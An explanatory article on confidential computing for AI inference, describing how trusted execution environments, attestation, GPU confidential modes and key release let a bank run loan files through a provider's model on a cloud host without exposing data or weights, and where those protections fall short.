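# Black-box computation for enterprises: using shared AI without exposing company data

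## The problem: computing on data that nobody else may read

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for running software on a machine whose owner cannot read the data it processes. Features of the processor prevent the machine's administrators from accessing a region of memory. Companies mostly encounter confidential computing when they want to use an AI model and machines they do not own to process documents they may not show to outsiders.

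Suppose a bank wants a language model to review its loan files and flag those with inconsistent income figures. The files contain tax returns, bank statements and letters explaining missed payments. The model belongs to an AI company that does not give out copies. Neither firm has enough of the graphics processors (GPUs) that such models run on, so the files and the model must both be loaded onto a computer in a cloud company's data centre.

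In this arrangement the bank is the data owner, the AI company is the model provider, and the cloud company, including its administrators and the system software they control, is the host. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, sets out what each party wants. The data owner wants to hide the inputs and outputs from the other two. The outputs matter as much as the files, since a note that a stated salary does not match a tax return exposes the borrower even if the return stays hidden. The model provider wants to hide the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and the architecture, which is the order and layout of the calculations that use them. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, and anyone who copies them along with the architecture has the model. The host,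 which has no secret of its own at stake, wants to run the service while assuring the other two that it cannot see what they want hidden.

The host has a different worry, that a customer's program may be malicious and attack the machine. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, includes this threat in its account of the problem. Operators have long dealt with it by confining programs they do not trust. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, observes in its *Technology brief* that confidential computing essentially reverses this problem, because the program now needs protection from the machine.

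The parties can also have different roles. If the model provider installs its model in the bank's own data centre, the bank becomes the host, and the provider has to worry that the bank's administrators might copy the weights. If several banks pool transaction records to detect fraud, each bank is a counterparty to the others and is willing to contribute to a joint result but not to show its customers' records.

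Protecting the data and protecting the model are separate design tasks. For example, a cloud company could keep its own staff from seeing the provider's weights but still decrypt every customer's prompt on arrival, which would leave the bank's data no better protected.

### Why encrypting files and connections is not enough

Engineers distinguish between data at rest (in storage), data in transit (crossing a network) and data in use (being processed in memory). *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a reference text from an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, treats protecting data at rest and in transit as common practice and protecting data in use as a newer area of work. The bank can encrypt its loan files on disk and in transit, and the model provider can encrypt its stored weights, but both have to decrypt their data before the model can run.

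A language model can't do useful arithmetic on data encrypted with an ordinary cipher. The model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, where a typical operation multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of weights. If one row of the grid holds the weights 2 and −1 and the inputs are 3 and 4, the result for that row is 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. An ordinary cipher would turn the 3 and the 4 into strings of bits that look random. A processor could still multiply those strings by the weights, but decrypting the result would give nonsense instead of 2. Encrypting the weights would cause the same problem. So the inputs and the weights must both be readable wherever the multiplication happens, and the answer is readable there too. Cryptographers have built schemes that permit arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the speed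 and scale of inference, the running of a trained model on a request.

Much more than the loan file is exposed during this process. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), data in use includes the prompts, the tokens (word fragments) that the model generates, the activations (intermediate results that pass between layers) and the KV cache (stored intermediate results for the text so far). The model's weights are also in memory.

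In a shared cloud, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that an ordinary hypervisor can read and write everything in a virtual machine's memory and registers, and can pause or copy the virtual machine at will. An administrator who wanted the bank's loan files could therefore copy the memory during the review and get whichever files the model was reading at that moment, without breaking any encryption.

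Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and segmented networks. Asad and colleagues call these controls administrative because they govern how people behave but leave the underlying access in place. A model provider's promise to delete prompts after processing them (zero data retention) is also an administrative control. The provider may keep its promise, but the bank cannot check this from outside.

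### What "black box" means here

In black-box computation, the people who run the machine cannot see the calculation. They supply the electricity, start and stop the work, and watch encrypted traffic go in and out.

In AI, "black box" more commonly describes a model whose answers nobody can explain, even with every weight in front of them. That kind of opacity is different from hiding a computation from the host, and neither implies the other. A bank could compute an easily explained credit score, with three published coefficients, inside a box that the host cannot open. A researcher running a downloaded model on a laptop can inspect every number in memory and may still have no idea why the model flagged a particular loan.

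The program inside the box does not have to be secret. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it is a generic loader that contains no secrets and receives the encrypted weights and prompts only after it has started, so all the parties can read its source code. They need to, because a data owner cannot watch the program run and needs another reason to believe that it does not copy the loan files out.

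### Closing the box in hardware

The closed region is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that unauthorized parties cannot view data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. Without protection for the code, a host that cannot read the loan files could replace the review program with one that prints them.

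The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the basic cycle. The processor fetches encrypted data from the memory chips and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload. It computes on the plain values, then encrypts the results before they go back to memory. A hypervisor that reads the same memory gets only ciphertext. The arithmetic still requires plain values, but they exist only inside the hardware boundary. Security software could not enforce this boundary alone, because whoever controls the layer beneath the software can get around it, and the processor is about the lowest layer.

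A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system and applications, that runs as a TEE. Its main advantage is that the bank doesn't have to rewrite its software. Older designs protected only part of a program, called an enclave, so developers had to split their applications in two. But a confidential VM puts an entire operating system inside the protected boundary, where a bug in it can expose the data.

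A TEE would be of little use if the host could merely claim to be running one. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings that the host loaded into the TEE, and it changes if anyone alters them. Attestation delivers that measurement, along with details of the hardware, in a report signed with a key that the chip holds and its manufacturer certifies. Costan and Devadas explain in *Intel SGX Explained* that the machine's owner can load any software into the protected container, but the user will refuse to send data to a container whose hash is not the expected one.

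A matching hash shows which program is running, but not whether that program can be trusted. Asad and colleagues point out that if someone has planted a backdoor in the software, the chip will correctly report the hash of the backdoored version. Someone therefore has to examine the program beforehand and publish its hash.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people whose failure would break the protection. On an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the processor, the host's firmware and operating system, the hypervisor, the staff who control them, and the customer's own software. A confidential virtual machine is meant to remove the host's software and the staff who control it from that list, leaving the chip, the manufacturer's firmware and everything inside the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated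 trust in one, the chipmaker. AI work usually requires trusting two chipmakers, because the processor and the GPU tend to come from different companies.

### From enclaves to GPUs

Intel brought enclaves to its mainstream processors in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). In an early review, Costan and Devadas concluded that a security-conscious developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation". AMD followed in 2016 with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which gave each virtual machine its own encryption key. AMD (2020) describes SEV as the first technology for this family of processors designed to isolate virtual machines from the hypervisor. SEV left the processor's registers readable, a gap that AMD addressed in 2017. Both versions were designed for a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious. The next version, SEV-SNP, is designed for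 a malicious one and also checks that a virtual machine reads back what it last wrote to its private memory. According to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, chips with SEV-SNP date from 2021. Intel's counterpart for whole virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

None of this covered the GPU, where a large model does most of its arithmetic. A confidential VM could protect the bank's prompt in the processor's memory but then had to send it to an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, which isolates the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM. NVIDIA opened this mode to early users in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) announced that Microsoft's cloud had begun general sales of confidential VMs with H100s in September 2024. So the combination the bank needs, with processor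 and GPU inside one protected boundary, has been an ordinary commercial product only since 2024.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

NVIDIA and ANSSI disagree about how well the combination works. In its launch post for the H100 feature, NVIDIA called confidential computing "the ideal solution" for protecting both models and data. ANSSI says it improves security as an added layer of defence, but does not protect well enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. An independent certificate would help buyers choose between these views, but none existed when ANSSI wrote in October 2025, because Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, had no profile for this kind of remote execution. Buyers have to rely on several kinds of partial evidence.

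Specifications and design papers show what a system is meant to do. In a notice on the cover of its SEV-SNP white paper, AMD tells readers to take each description as "a goal that AMD strived to achieve". Specifications are still strong evidence of a system's limits, so customers should assume that they have no protection from any attack the maker lists as out of scope. Prototypes also show that the parts fit together and produce a correct result, but a prototype that nobody has tried to break is weak evidence of security.

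Benchmarks measure how much the protection reduces speed or adds delay for a particular chip, model and workload. They do not test whether the protection holds.

A working laboratory attack disproves a claim of protection for the hardware and firmware tested, given the access the researchers had, but doesn't by itself show that a real insider could do the same. The absence of a published attack is much weaker evidence that a system does protect data, particularly for GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found most of the mode's components closed to outside inspection, so researchers have had less to examine.

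Disputes over customer data show what happens to the alternative, a written promise, when a court or an investigator wants the records. Deployed services show what a customer can check. A bank, for example, can find out whether the host gives it a signed attestation report, whether the measurement in that report matches software that someone outside the company has examined, and whether its own systems will withhold the loan files if the two don't match.

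## How a protected request is processed, according to the design documents

Most of the work in confidential inference happens before the bank sends its first loan file. Someone builds the program that runs inside the TEE, the model provider encrypts its weights, and the machine starts and produces evidence about itself. The model provider and the bank then check that evidence separately, because each has its own secret to hand over.

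### Building the program and encrypting the model

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic consists of a build environment, a procedure for provisioning the model, and an inference service. The build environment produces the loader, which decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model on each prompt. The bank can read the loader's source code, but the machine runs a compiled version, and whoever compiles it could add code that copies the loan files out.

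A reproducible build removes the need to trust that person. Everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so the bank can compile its own copy and compare it with the published one. The later steps, which package the program into a container and then into an image for the TEE, have to be reproducible too. Asad and colleagues point out that even a timestamp embedded in a binary changes the measurement. Where a reproducible build is impractical, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or adopting a binary that an outside party has already checked.

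Once the build is final, anyone can calculate the measurement that a correctly started machine should report. Both the model provider and the bank will need this reference value later.

To set up the model, the provider encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key management system (KMS). A KMS decrypts data for authorized callers but doesn't give out its own keys. The provider can then keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an experimental version that ships the weights as an encrypted container image (container images are a standard format for distributing cloud software).

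The model provider also has to decide where the KMS runs. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own KMS, which may already support rules that release keys only to TEEs. But an attacker who took over the provider's administrator account there could edit the rule and decrypt the weights outside a TEE. The provider could instead run a KMS on its own machine, but it would have to secure the network connection and write code that validates attestation reports correctly. Or it could run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the protected boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the RAND Corporation's guidance on securing weights as effectively requiring this last option for models with dangerous capabilities. They also warn that it is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no persistent storage for a key.

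### Starting the confidential VM

The host starts the confidential VM and copies in its initial software. The host can read everything it loads at this stage, so the loader contains no secrets.

On an AMD machine, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates an encryption key for the new VM and hashes each page of memory as the host loads it. According to Asad and colleagues, each new digest is the SHA-384 hash of a record that contains the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. Because each digest feeds into the next, changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final digest. In a typical launch, the final digest covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's command line and the starting state of the processor.

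Intel splits the measurement across several registers. Its TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor, records the measurement of the VM's firmware in one register. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes four more registers for software that loads afterwards. The firmware hashes its own configuration into the first of these, and the kernel and boot settings into the second. Each update replaces the register's value with the SHA-384 hash of the old value joined to the new entry, so later software can't erase an earlier entry. A customer who checked only the firmware register would not know which kernel the firmware had loaded.

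Neither launch measurement covers the weights, which arrive later. The same loader can run many models, and its launch measurement would be the same for all of them. If the bank wants evidence that it is using a particular model, the loader has to hash the weights and commit to that hash in the attestation report.

### How the processor protects the VM's memory

An engine in the memory controller encrypts and decrypts the data, and each memory access carries a tag that identifies which VM's key to use. The hypervisor assigns the tags, but it can't read the keys, and neither can the bank or the model provider. The keys exist only inside the processor, which discards them when the VM ends.

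This encryption is deterministic, so the same 16 bytes written twice to the same address produce the same ciphertext. Suppose one block of memory holds only a yes-or-no flag, rewritten for each loan file as the review proceeds. A host that could watch the ciphertext would see it switch between two patterns, and might work out which loans the model had flagged. According to Intel (2026), TDX prevents software from doing this by returning a fixed pattern whenever the host reads a VM's private memory. AMD's recent chips have a similar feature called ciphertext hiding, but it is optional, so a customer on AMD hardware needs to check that it is on. Intel claims only partial confidentiality against physical attacks, such as attaching equipment to the memory chips.

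Encryption also doesn't stop the host from rearranging memory. A VM uses its own addresses, and a translation table maps each one to a physical page. On AMD machines the hypervisor still controls that table, so without further protection it could make the VM read the wrong page. SEV-SNP therefore adds the Reverse Map Table, which records which VM owns each physical page, the address at which the page should appear, and whether the VM has accepted it there.

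Asad and colleagues trace what happens when a hypervisor tries to swap a page:

1. The VM stores an applicant's income at its address A, which maps to physical page X. The ownership table lists X as belonging to this VM at address A, and the VM has accepted it.
2. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same VM at the same address, and changes the translation table so that A now leads to Y. The hardware automatically marks Y as not yet accepted.
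3. The VM reads address A. The owner and the address both match, but the VM has never accepted Y, so the hardware raises an exception.
4. The VM knows that it accepted a page at A earlier, so only the hypervisor can have caused the exception. It should shut down.

The protection depends on that last step. If the VM's software accepted the new page and carried on, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will.

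Intel takes the translation table for private memory away from the hypervisor and gives it to the TDX Module, which also records who owns each page. According to *CAEC* (2025), a paper on sharing memory between confidential VMs, AMD's hardware checks the ownership table at the end of each memory access, while the TDX Module checks its record when it creates a new mapping. Intel's approach therefore relies more on the module's software being correct. That software is part of the trusted computing base, and Intel's attestation evidence includes its measurement and version.

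The two designs also handle direct overwriting differently. AMD's hardware checks ownership before it lets the hypervisor write to a page. Intel's allows the write but clears an ownership bit attached to that 64-byte piece of memory. When the VM next reads it, the processor detects the change and the TDX Module shuts the VM down. Neither design lets the host alter the bank's work unnoticed, though the host can still destroy it.

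The host can still detect when the VM pauses and which memory pages it accesses. It can also read anything the VM puts in shared memory. The VM needs shared memory for network and disk traffic, so its software has to encrypt that traffic.

### Bringing the GPU inside the boundary

When the confidential VM starts, the GPU is still an ordinary device on a connection that the host controls. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the VM, has to set up the protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructs the process on an H100.

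The GPU first checks NVIDIA's signatures on its own firmware. The driver and a control processor on the GPU then establish a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different engines, transfer directions and privilege levels. The host carries their messages without gaining access to the secret. The GPU reserves most of its memory as a compute protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reading it.

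The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. The team wrote a program that read the entire register space, about 4.2 million fields, as a hostile host might. About 8% of the fields returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving those 1,042 fields readable is harmless.

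Unlike the VM's main memory, the protected region holds unencrypted data. The region is inside the same package as the chip, and the design relies on the firewall to keep software out and on the package being hard to probe without destroying it.

The VM then needs to verify that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode. A verifier program sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and 64 measurement records. The signing key is derived from a secret fused into the chip and the firmware the GPU has loaded. The verifier follows a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own stored copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference files NVIDIA publishes. This comparison shows only whether the GPU is running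 firmware NVIDIA approved. If all the measurements match, the VM can switch the GPU to its ready state.

On the H100, the driver and GPU negotiate their keys before the attestation check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the newer Blackwell chips release their session keys only after attestation succeeds.

### Moving data between processor and GPU

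The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so data travels through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. To send a prompt, software in the VM encrypts it with a session key and places the ciphertext in the buffer. An engine on the GPU collects the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Answers come back the same way, encrypted with a different key. A counter changes with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host puts it back into the buffer.

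The host can read the buffer, but should find only ciphertext there. But the IBM and Ohio State team also found some unencrypted data, including the headers of the command queues and the pointers that show which command comes next. A host could reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing those pointers, although it could not forge one. The team could not fully trace the path that carries prompts and weights, which matters most to the bank, because NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software handles it. They saw CUDA fetch the right keys and call encryption routines, and inferred the rest.

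Newer hardware is meant to make the staging buffer unnecessary. With Trusted I/O, the VM verifies the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly over an encrypted connection. The processor, the GPU and the operating system must all support this, and Linux gained the first parts of that support only in February 2026.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast links called NVLink. These results derive from the prompt, so they need protection too. On the H100, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Blackwell encrypts both. A bank that is told its model runs on "confidential GPUs" should ask which generation they are and how many the model is split across.

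### Accelerators with and without their own protection

The H100 is one example of an accelerator, which is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's term for any chip that speeds up AI calculations. They describe two ways to include an accelerator in a confidential system.

In the first, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. The most closed version keeps the decryption key only inside the accelerator, so the processor passes along ciphertext it can't read and doesn't need a TEE. With NVIDIA's GPUs, the data is instead unencrypted inside the confidential VM, which encrypts it again for the GPU. This system needs two TEEs, and a flaw in either can expose the loan files.

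The second design, called bridging, is for accelerators without these features. It connects the accelerator to a TEE on the processor. Either the processor's hardware or the hypervisor can ensure that only the TEE has access to the accelerator. Alternatively, the designers can treat the entire VM, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE, which means trusting the VM's whole operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that bridging "is not airtight", because the data crosses from processor to accelerator unencrypted. If the bank's requests were processed this way, someone able to tap that connection could read the prompts. The accelerator also needs some way to isolate its memory and turn off its debugging tools.

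### Releasing the model key

The machine is now running, but it holds no secrets. The model provider's KMS checks signed evidence from the processor and the GPU to determine whether the machine may decrypt the weights.

AMD and Intel sign this evidence in different ways. AMD's Secure Processor signs the report directly, with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip and from its firmware version. Older firmware therefore has a different key, so its reports can't be mistaken for those of an updated version. On Intel machines, the processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust in confidential VMs, explains that an SGX enclave then verifies this report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The signed report is called a quote. TDX customers therefore also depend on SGX, the older technology that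 TDX otherwise replaces for this purpose.

NVIDIA sets out the release procedure in its design for confidential containers:

1. An agent inside the confidential VM contacts a key broker outside it and sends the evidence from the processor and the GPU.
2. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with the reference values. The service can ask Intel's or NVIDIA's own verification service to check the evidence from their chips.
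3. If everything matches, the broker gives the agent a token.
4. The agent uses the token to request the model key, which the broker fetches from the KMS and sends to the VM.
5. The software in the VM decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

All of these messages pass through the host, so the data key needs protection in transit. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE generates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. The KMS checks the report, then encrypts the data key with that public key. Only the TEE has the private key, so the host can't decrypt the data key. The KMS and the TEE can now decrypt the weights, but the bank and the host cannot.

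### Administrators who can log in to the VM

Cloud companies often deploy software with Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across many machines and restarts any container that fails. Its smallest unit is the pod, a group of one or more containers. Ordinary pods on one machine share the host's operating system kernel. Confidential containers run each pod in its own small confidential VM, and download and unpack the pod's software inside that VM. Companies can therefore keep their existing deployment tools without letting the host see the contents.

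This arrangement gives administrators a new way into the confidential VM. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) observes that a Kubernetes administrator can normally run *kubectl exec* to open a session inside a container. If nothing blocks the command, the administrator gets root access inside the confidential VM. Memory encryption does not protect the data in this case, because the processor decrypts it for any software that runs inside the VM. NVIDIA's design includes policies that restrict what the infrastructure can ask of the VM, and a customer should read them to see whether they block commands like this one.

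EnclaveX deals with the problem by releasing secrets to the application instead of to the whole VM. The customer first checks a central attestation service, which runs in its own TEE, and gives it a policy. When the confidential VM starts, a module in its kernel collects evidence about the VM and the GPU and sends it to the service, which responds with a signing key. The module then hashes the AI application as it runs and signs the result. The service sends the decryption keys to the application only if that hash also fits the policy. The kernel also disables the tools that could dump the application's memory.

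An administrator who opens a session in the VM should then be unable to find or copy the keys. But the VM's kernel enforces the separation between the administrator and the application, so a kernel bug that gave the administrator full control would defeat it. The hardware would still separate the host from the VM.

### Opening the bank's session

Once the weights are in place, the bank needs a private way to send its files. Many services encrypt the connection with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, but decrypt the prompt at the entry point to the cloud company's network, where the host can read it before passing it on. To keep the data private, the encryption has to end inside the TEE.

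The bank could use its own KMS to ensure that only an attested TEE can decrypt the files. More commonly, it asks the TEE for an attestation report and encrypts its data with a key authenticated by the report. It then has to rule out two ways it could be deceived.

The first is replay. Suppose the host saved a valid report last year, before researchers found a serious flaw in the loader. It now runs the flawed version, or no TEE at all, and shows the bank the old report, whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the bank sends a nonce, a long random number it has never used before, and the TEE has to include it in the report. An old report can't contain a number the bank has just chosen, and the host can't insert it afterwards because the signature covers the whole report.

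The second trick is relay, and a nonce does not stop it. An attacker who sits between the bank and the service can forward the bank's nonce to a genuine TEE, receive a fresh and valid report, and pass it back. But the bank's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer, so the bank would send its loan files there instead of to the TEE it checked. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the general point that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

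The remedy is to bind the session's key to the report. The TEE generates a key pair for the TLS connection, keeps the private key in its protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key into a 64-byte field that the chip signs with the rest of the report. The bank checks that hash against the public key of the connection it is using. An attacker who relays the report can't complete the connection without the private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore classifies designs that bind only a nonce as weak. It concludes that when a design binds the server's certificate, a relay works only if the attacker obtains the matching private key or the chip's signing key.

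Services with many customers often put the attestation report inside a TLS certificate. Every customer receives the same certificate, so it can't contain each customer's nonce, and the service needs another way to show that the report is recent. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes, uses certificates that expire quickly. To renew one, the software has to attest again, and the certificate service checks its current measurement against a list of approved ones. A machine that fails this check goes out of service when its certificate expires. This makes the connection simpler for customers, but the report they receive is slightly older.

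### Checking a report line by line

The table below shows a simplified attestation report from an AMD machine. All its values are invented, and the field names follow the description by Asad and colleagues. In this example, the TEE has filled the 64 bytes of report data with a 32-byte hash of its public key and a 32-byte nonce.

| Line of the mock report | Invented value | What the bank's software checks |
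|---|---|---|
| Signature | 88b7…2e5c | Valid under this chip's certificate, which leads to AMD's root certificate |
| Chip ID | 19aa…60d3 | Same as in the certificate |
| Reported firmware version | 27 | At least 25, the bank's minimum |
| Policy | Debugging off, ciphertext hiding required | Both settings present |
| Platform information | Ciphertext hiding active, memory alias check complete | Both settings present |
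| Privilege level | 0 | The level at which the loader should run |
| Measurement | 7c1e…a94b | Equal to the reference value from the bank's own build |
| Report data, first half | e83d…104f | Equal to the hash of the public key in the current TLS connection |
| Report data, second half | 5f02…c7b6 | Equal to the nonce the bank has just sent |

The bank checks the report's signature first, because without a valid one the host could have made up the rest of the report. It should use a stored copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one. It should also check whether AMD has revoked the chip's certificate. A valid signature and matching chip ID show that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, but not that the chip is running software the bank would want to use.

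Checking the firmware version guards against known flaws. A real report puts several version numbers in this line, and their layout depends on the chip generation. The policy line matters because the host could look inside a VM that has debugging on. The alias check confirms that no two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. Researchers have exploited such overlaps to get around the ownership table. The privilege level matters because AMD lets a VM divide itself into more and less trusted layers, and a report from the wrong layer could come from less protected software.

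If the measurement were 7c1f…03d8 instead, the bank would be connected to a genuine, up-to-date machine running a different program. That program might be a harmless update that nobody had told the bank about, or a version that saves every prompt. The bank can't tell which from the hash, so its software should refuse to send the files until someone has examined the new version.

The last two lines check the key hash to prevent relay attacks and the nonce to prevent replay attacks. If the key hash is wrong, the TEE is real but the connection ends somewhere else. If the nonce is wrong, the report may be old.

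This report does not describe the NVIDIA GPU. The bank can also request the GPU's own report and check the two together. Otherwise, the bank has to rely on the loader to refuse an unverified GPU, which it can do only if it has read the loader's code and the measurement matches.

### Running the model and returning the answer

If all the checks pass, the bank's software encrypts the prompt and the loan file with the TLS session key, which only it and the TEE hold. The host forwards the encrypted packets to the confidential VM. The packets' sender, timing, and size are visible to the host.

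The loader decrypts the request in the VM's private memory. The text is now unencrypted inside the TEE, so the loader must not write it to a log or an unencrypted disk. The software then splits the text into tokens and sends them through the staging buffer to the GPU, which already holds the weights and runs the model.

As the GPU produces the answer, it encrypts each piece and returns it through the staging buffer. The VM decrypts it, encrypts it again with the TLS session key and sends it back through the host's network. The bank's computer decrypts the answer, which might be that the income on page two of the application is higher than the figure on the tax return. The host sees only encrypted packets, and if the loader behaves as its source code specifies, the model provider sees nothing.

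Traces of the loan file may remain in GPU memory after the job ends. When the driver frees that memory, it sends the GPU signed commands to overwrite it with zeros, and the GPU checks the signature before running them. The IBM and Ohio State team also found that the signal confirming the erasure to the driver is unprotected, so a hostile host could tamper with it. As a second safeguard, when the GPU leaves the VM, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

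## Whom the design protects against, and what it assumes

In their paper on confidential inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's machines, network and storage. Each of the three parties also treats the other two as attackers. The paper adopts the Confidential Computing Consortium's aim of making a running TEE so hard or expensive to break into that it isn't worth trying, but doesn't guarantee that such an attacker will fail.

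A buyer needs a more specific list, such as the one in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*. NVIDIA claims protection against host administrators who try to read a confidential VM's memory, attackers who copy weights from a disk, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools. The claim does not cover malicious VM images from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, applications that log prompts, compromised administrators of the attestation or key-release service, side channels, or physical attacks. The table below takes the bank's point of view and combines this list with the risks Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

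| Adversary | Does the design protect the bank's data? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same machine | Yes, apart from side channels | The chip and its firmware isolate each VM correctly. If tenants share one serving program inside the TEE, that program has to keep them apart. |
| Host administrator | Yes, apart from side channels, but the administrator can still shut the service down | Debugging is off, and the administrator can't log in to the confidential VM. |
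| Compromised hypervisor | Yes, with the same exceptions | Software in the VM encrypts whatever passes through shared memory, and stops if the hardware detects interference. |
| Model provider's staff | Only if the bank can check the software | NVIDIA excludes malicious VM images and logging by the application. |
| Malicious software update | Partly | The update changes the measurement, so the bank can refuse it. If the attacker altered the build before anyone approved it, the bank's check will pass. |
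| Chipmaker | No | The chipmaker is honest, keeps its signing keys safe and ships hardware that nobody has tampered with. |
| Person with physical access | No, according to NVIDIA; Intel claims partial protection | The host guards the building and the equipment. |
| Court order | NVIDIA does not mention court orders | The recipient has no readable copy and can't get one without changing the software. |

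Side channels are a large exception to the protection against the host. AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* responds to researchers whose toolkit lets a malicious hypervisor observe a confidential VM through software side channels. AMD classes these techniques as known and outside its published threat model. Its newest processors block two of the routes, and for the rest AMD advises developers to write programs whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. This is realistic for a short encryption routine but much harder for the millions of lines of code that serve a large model.

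AMD takes a similar position on physical access. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone run their own code on the Secure Processor, the part of the chip that signs attestation reports. AMD released fixes in December 2025 but noted that the attack requires physical access and so falls outside the threat model. The host's own technicians have physical access, so the bank is much better protected against an administrator who works only through software than against one who can reach the hardware.

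The bank and the provider must also trust the people who control key release, since those people can edit the release policy and must keep it up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack called "bring your own vulnerable enclave", in which the attacker starts a retired loader with a known flaw. The chip reports the loader's measurement correctly, and the KMS releases the key if nobody has removed that version from the approved list. The bank must also remove such versions from its own list of acceptable measurements.

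A court can order the host to hand over what it has, but that is only encrypted data and traffic records. The model provider has no prompts to hand over if its software doesn't keep them. A court might order the provider to start keeping them, but the new code would change the measurement, and a bank that checks would notice before sending more files. A court could still order the bank to produce its own copies.

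### Attestation identifies the program but does not vouch for it

Whether the design protects company data from the model provider's staff depends on the main limit of attestation, which is that it verifies which code is running but not whether that code keeps data private. Suppose a developer at the provider, while debugging, adds a line to the loader that copies every prompt to storage the provider can read. The provider compiles the new loader and publishes its measurement. The host starts the loader, and the chip reports the measurement correctly. The report passes every check the bank's software makes, so the bank sends its loan files and the loader copies them to the provider's storage.

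Hardware that works correctly will run a harmful program just as it runs a useful one. A bug in a useful program can do the same damage. The launch measurement describes the program as it started, so it stays the same if an attacker later takes control through a flaw in the code that parses prompts. In a joint computation, even a program that works exactly as described may reveal one counterparty's records through the result.

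Publishing the source code is the obvious remedy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish shared source, which only the model provider and the host can read, from open source, which the bank can read too. With shared source, the bank relies on the host to have checked the code. With open source, the bank can look for the offending line itself, but there may be a lot of code to read. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, has 3.6 million lines of code, including its dependencies. Its developers made about 7,500 changes in a year, so a review goes out of date quickly.

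A reproducible build shows that the published source produced the running program, but not that the compiler and libraries are clean. If the bank and the provider use the same tampered compiler, they get identical files with the same backdoor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference that showed developers were downloading build tools for Intel's SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced those tools. Their paper recommends starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

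Even with good tools, the provider could give one customer a special version. A public log of approved versions makes this harder to hide. The log's operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in a tree and signs the hash at the top. Anyone who has kept an earlier top hash can check that the operator hasn't since removed or altered an entry. *AMORT-V1* (2026) uses this construction for attestation records from industrial controllers, so that a verifier can detect missing ones. If the bank accepts only measurements that appear in the log, the provider can't run a special loader for the bank without leaving a public record. But the log can include harmful versions as well as safe ones, so it helps only if someone examines the entries. The log's readers also need to compare top hashes with each other, or the operator could show them different logs.

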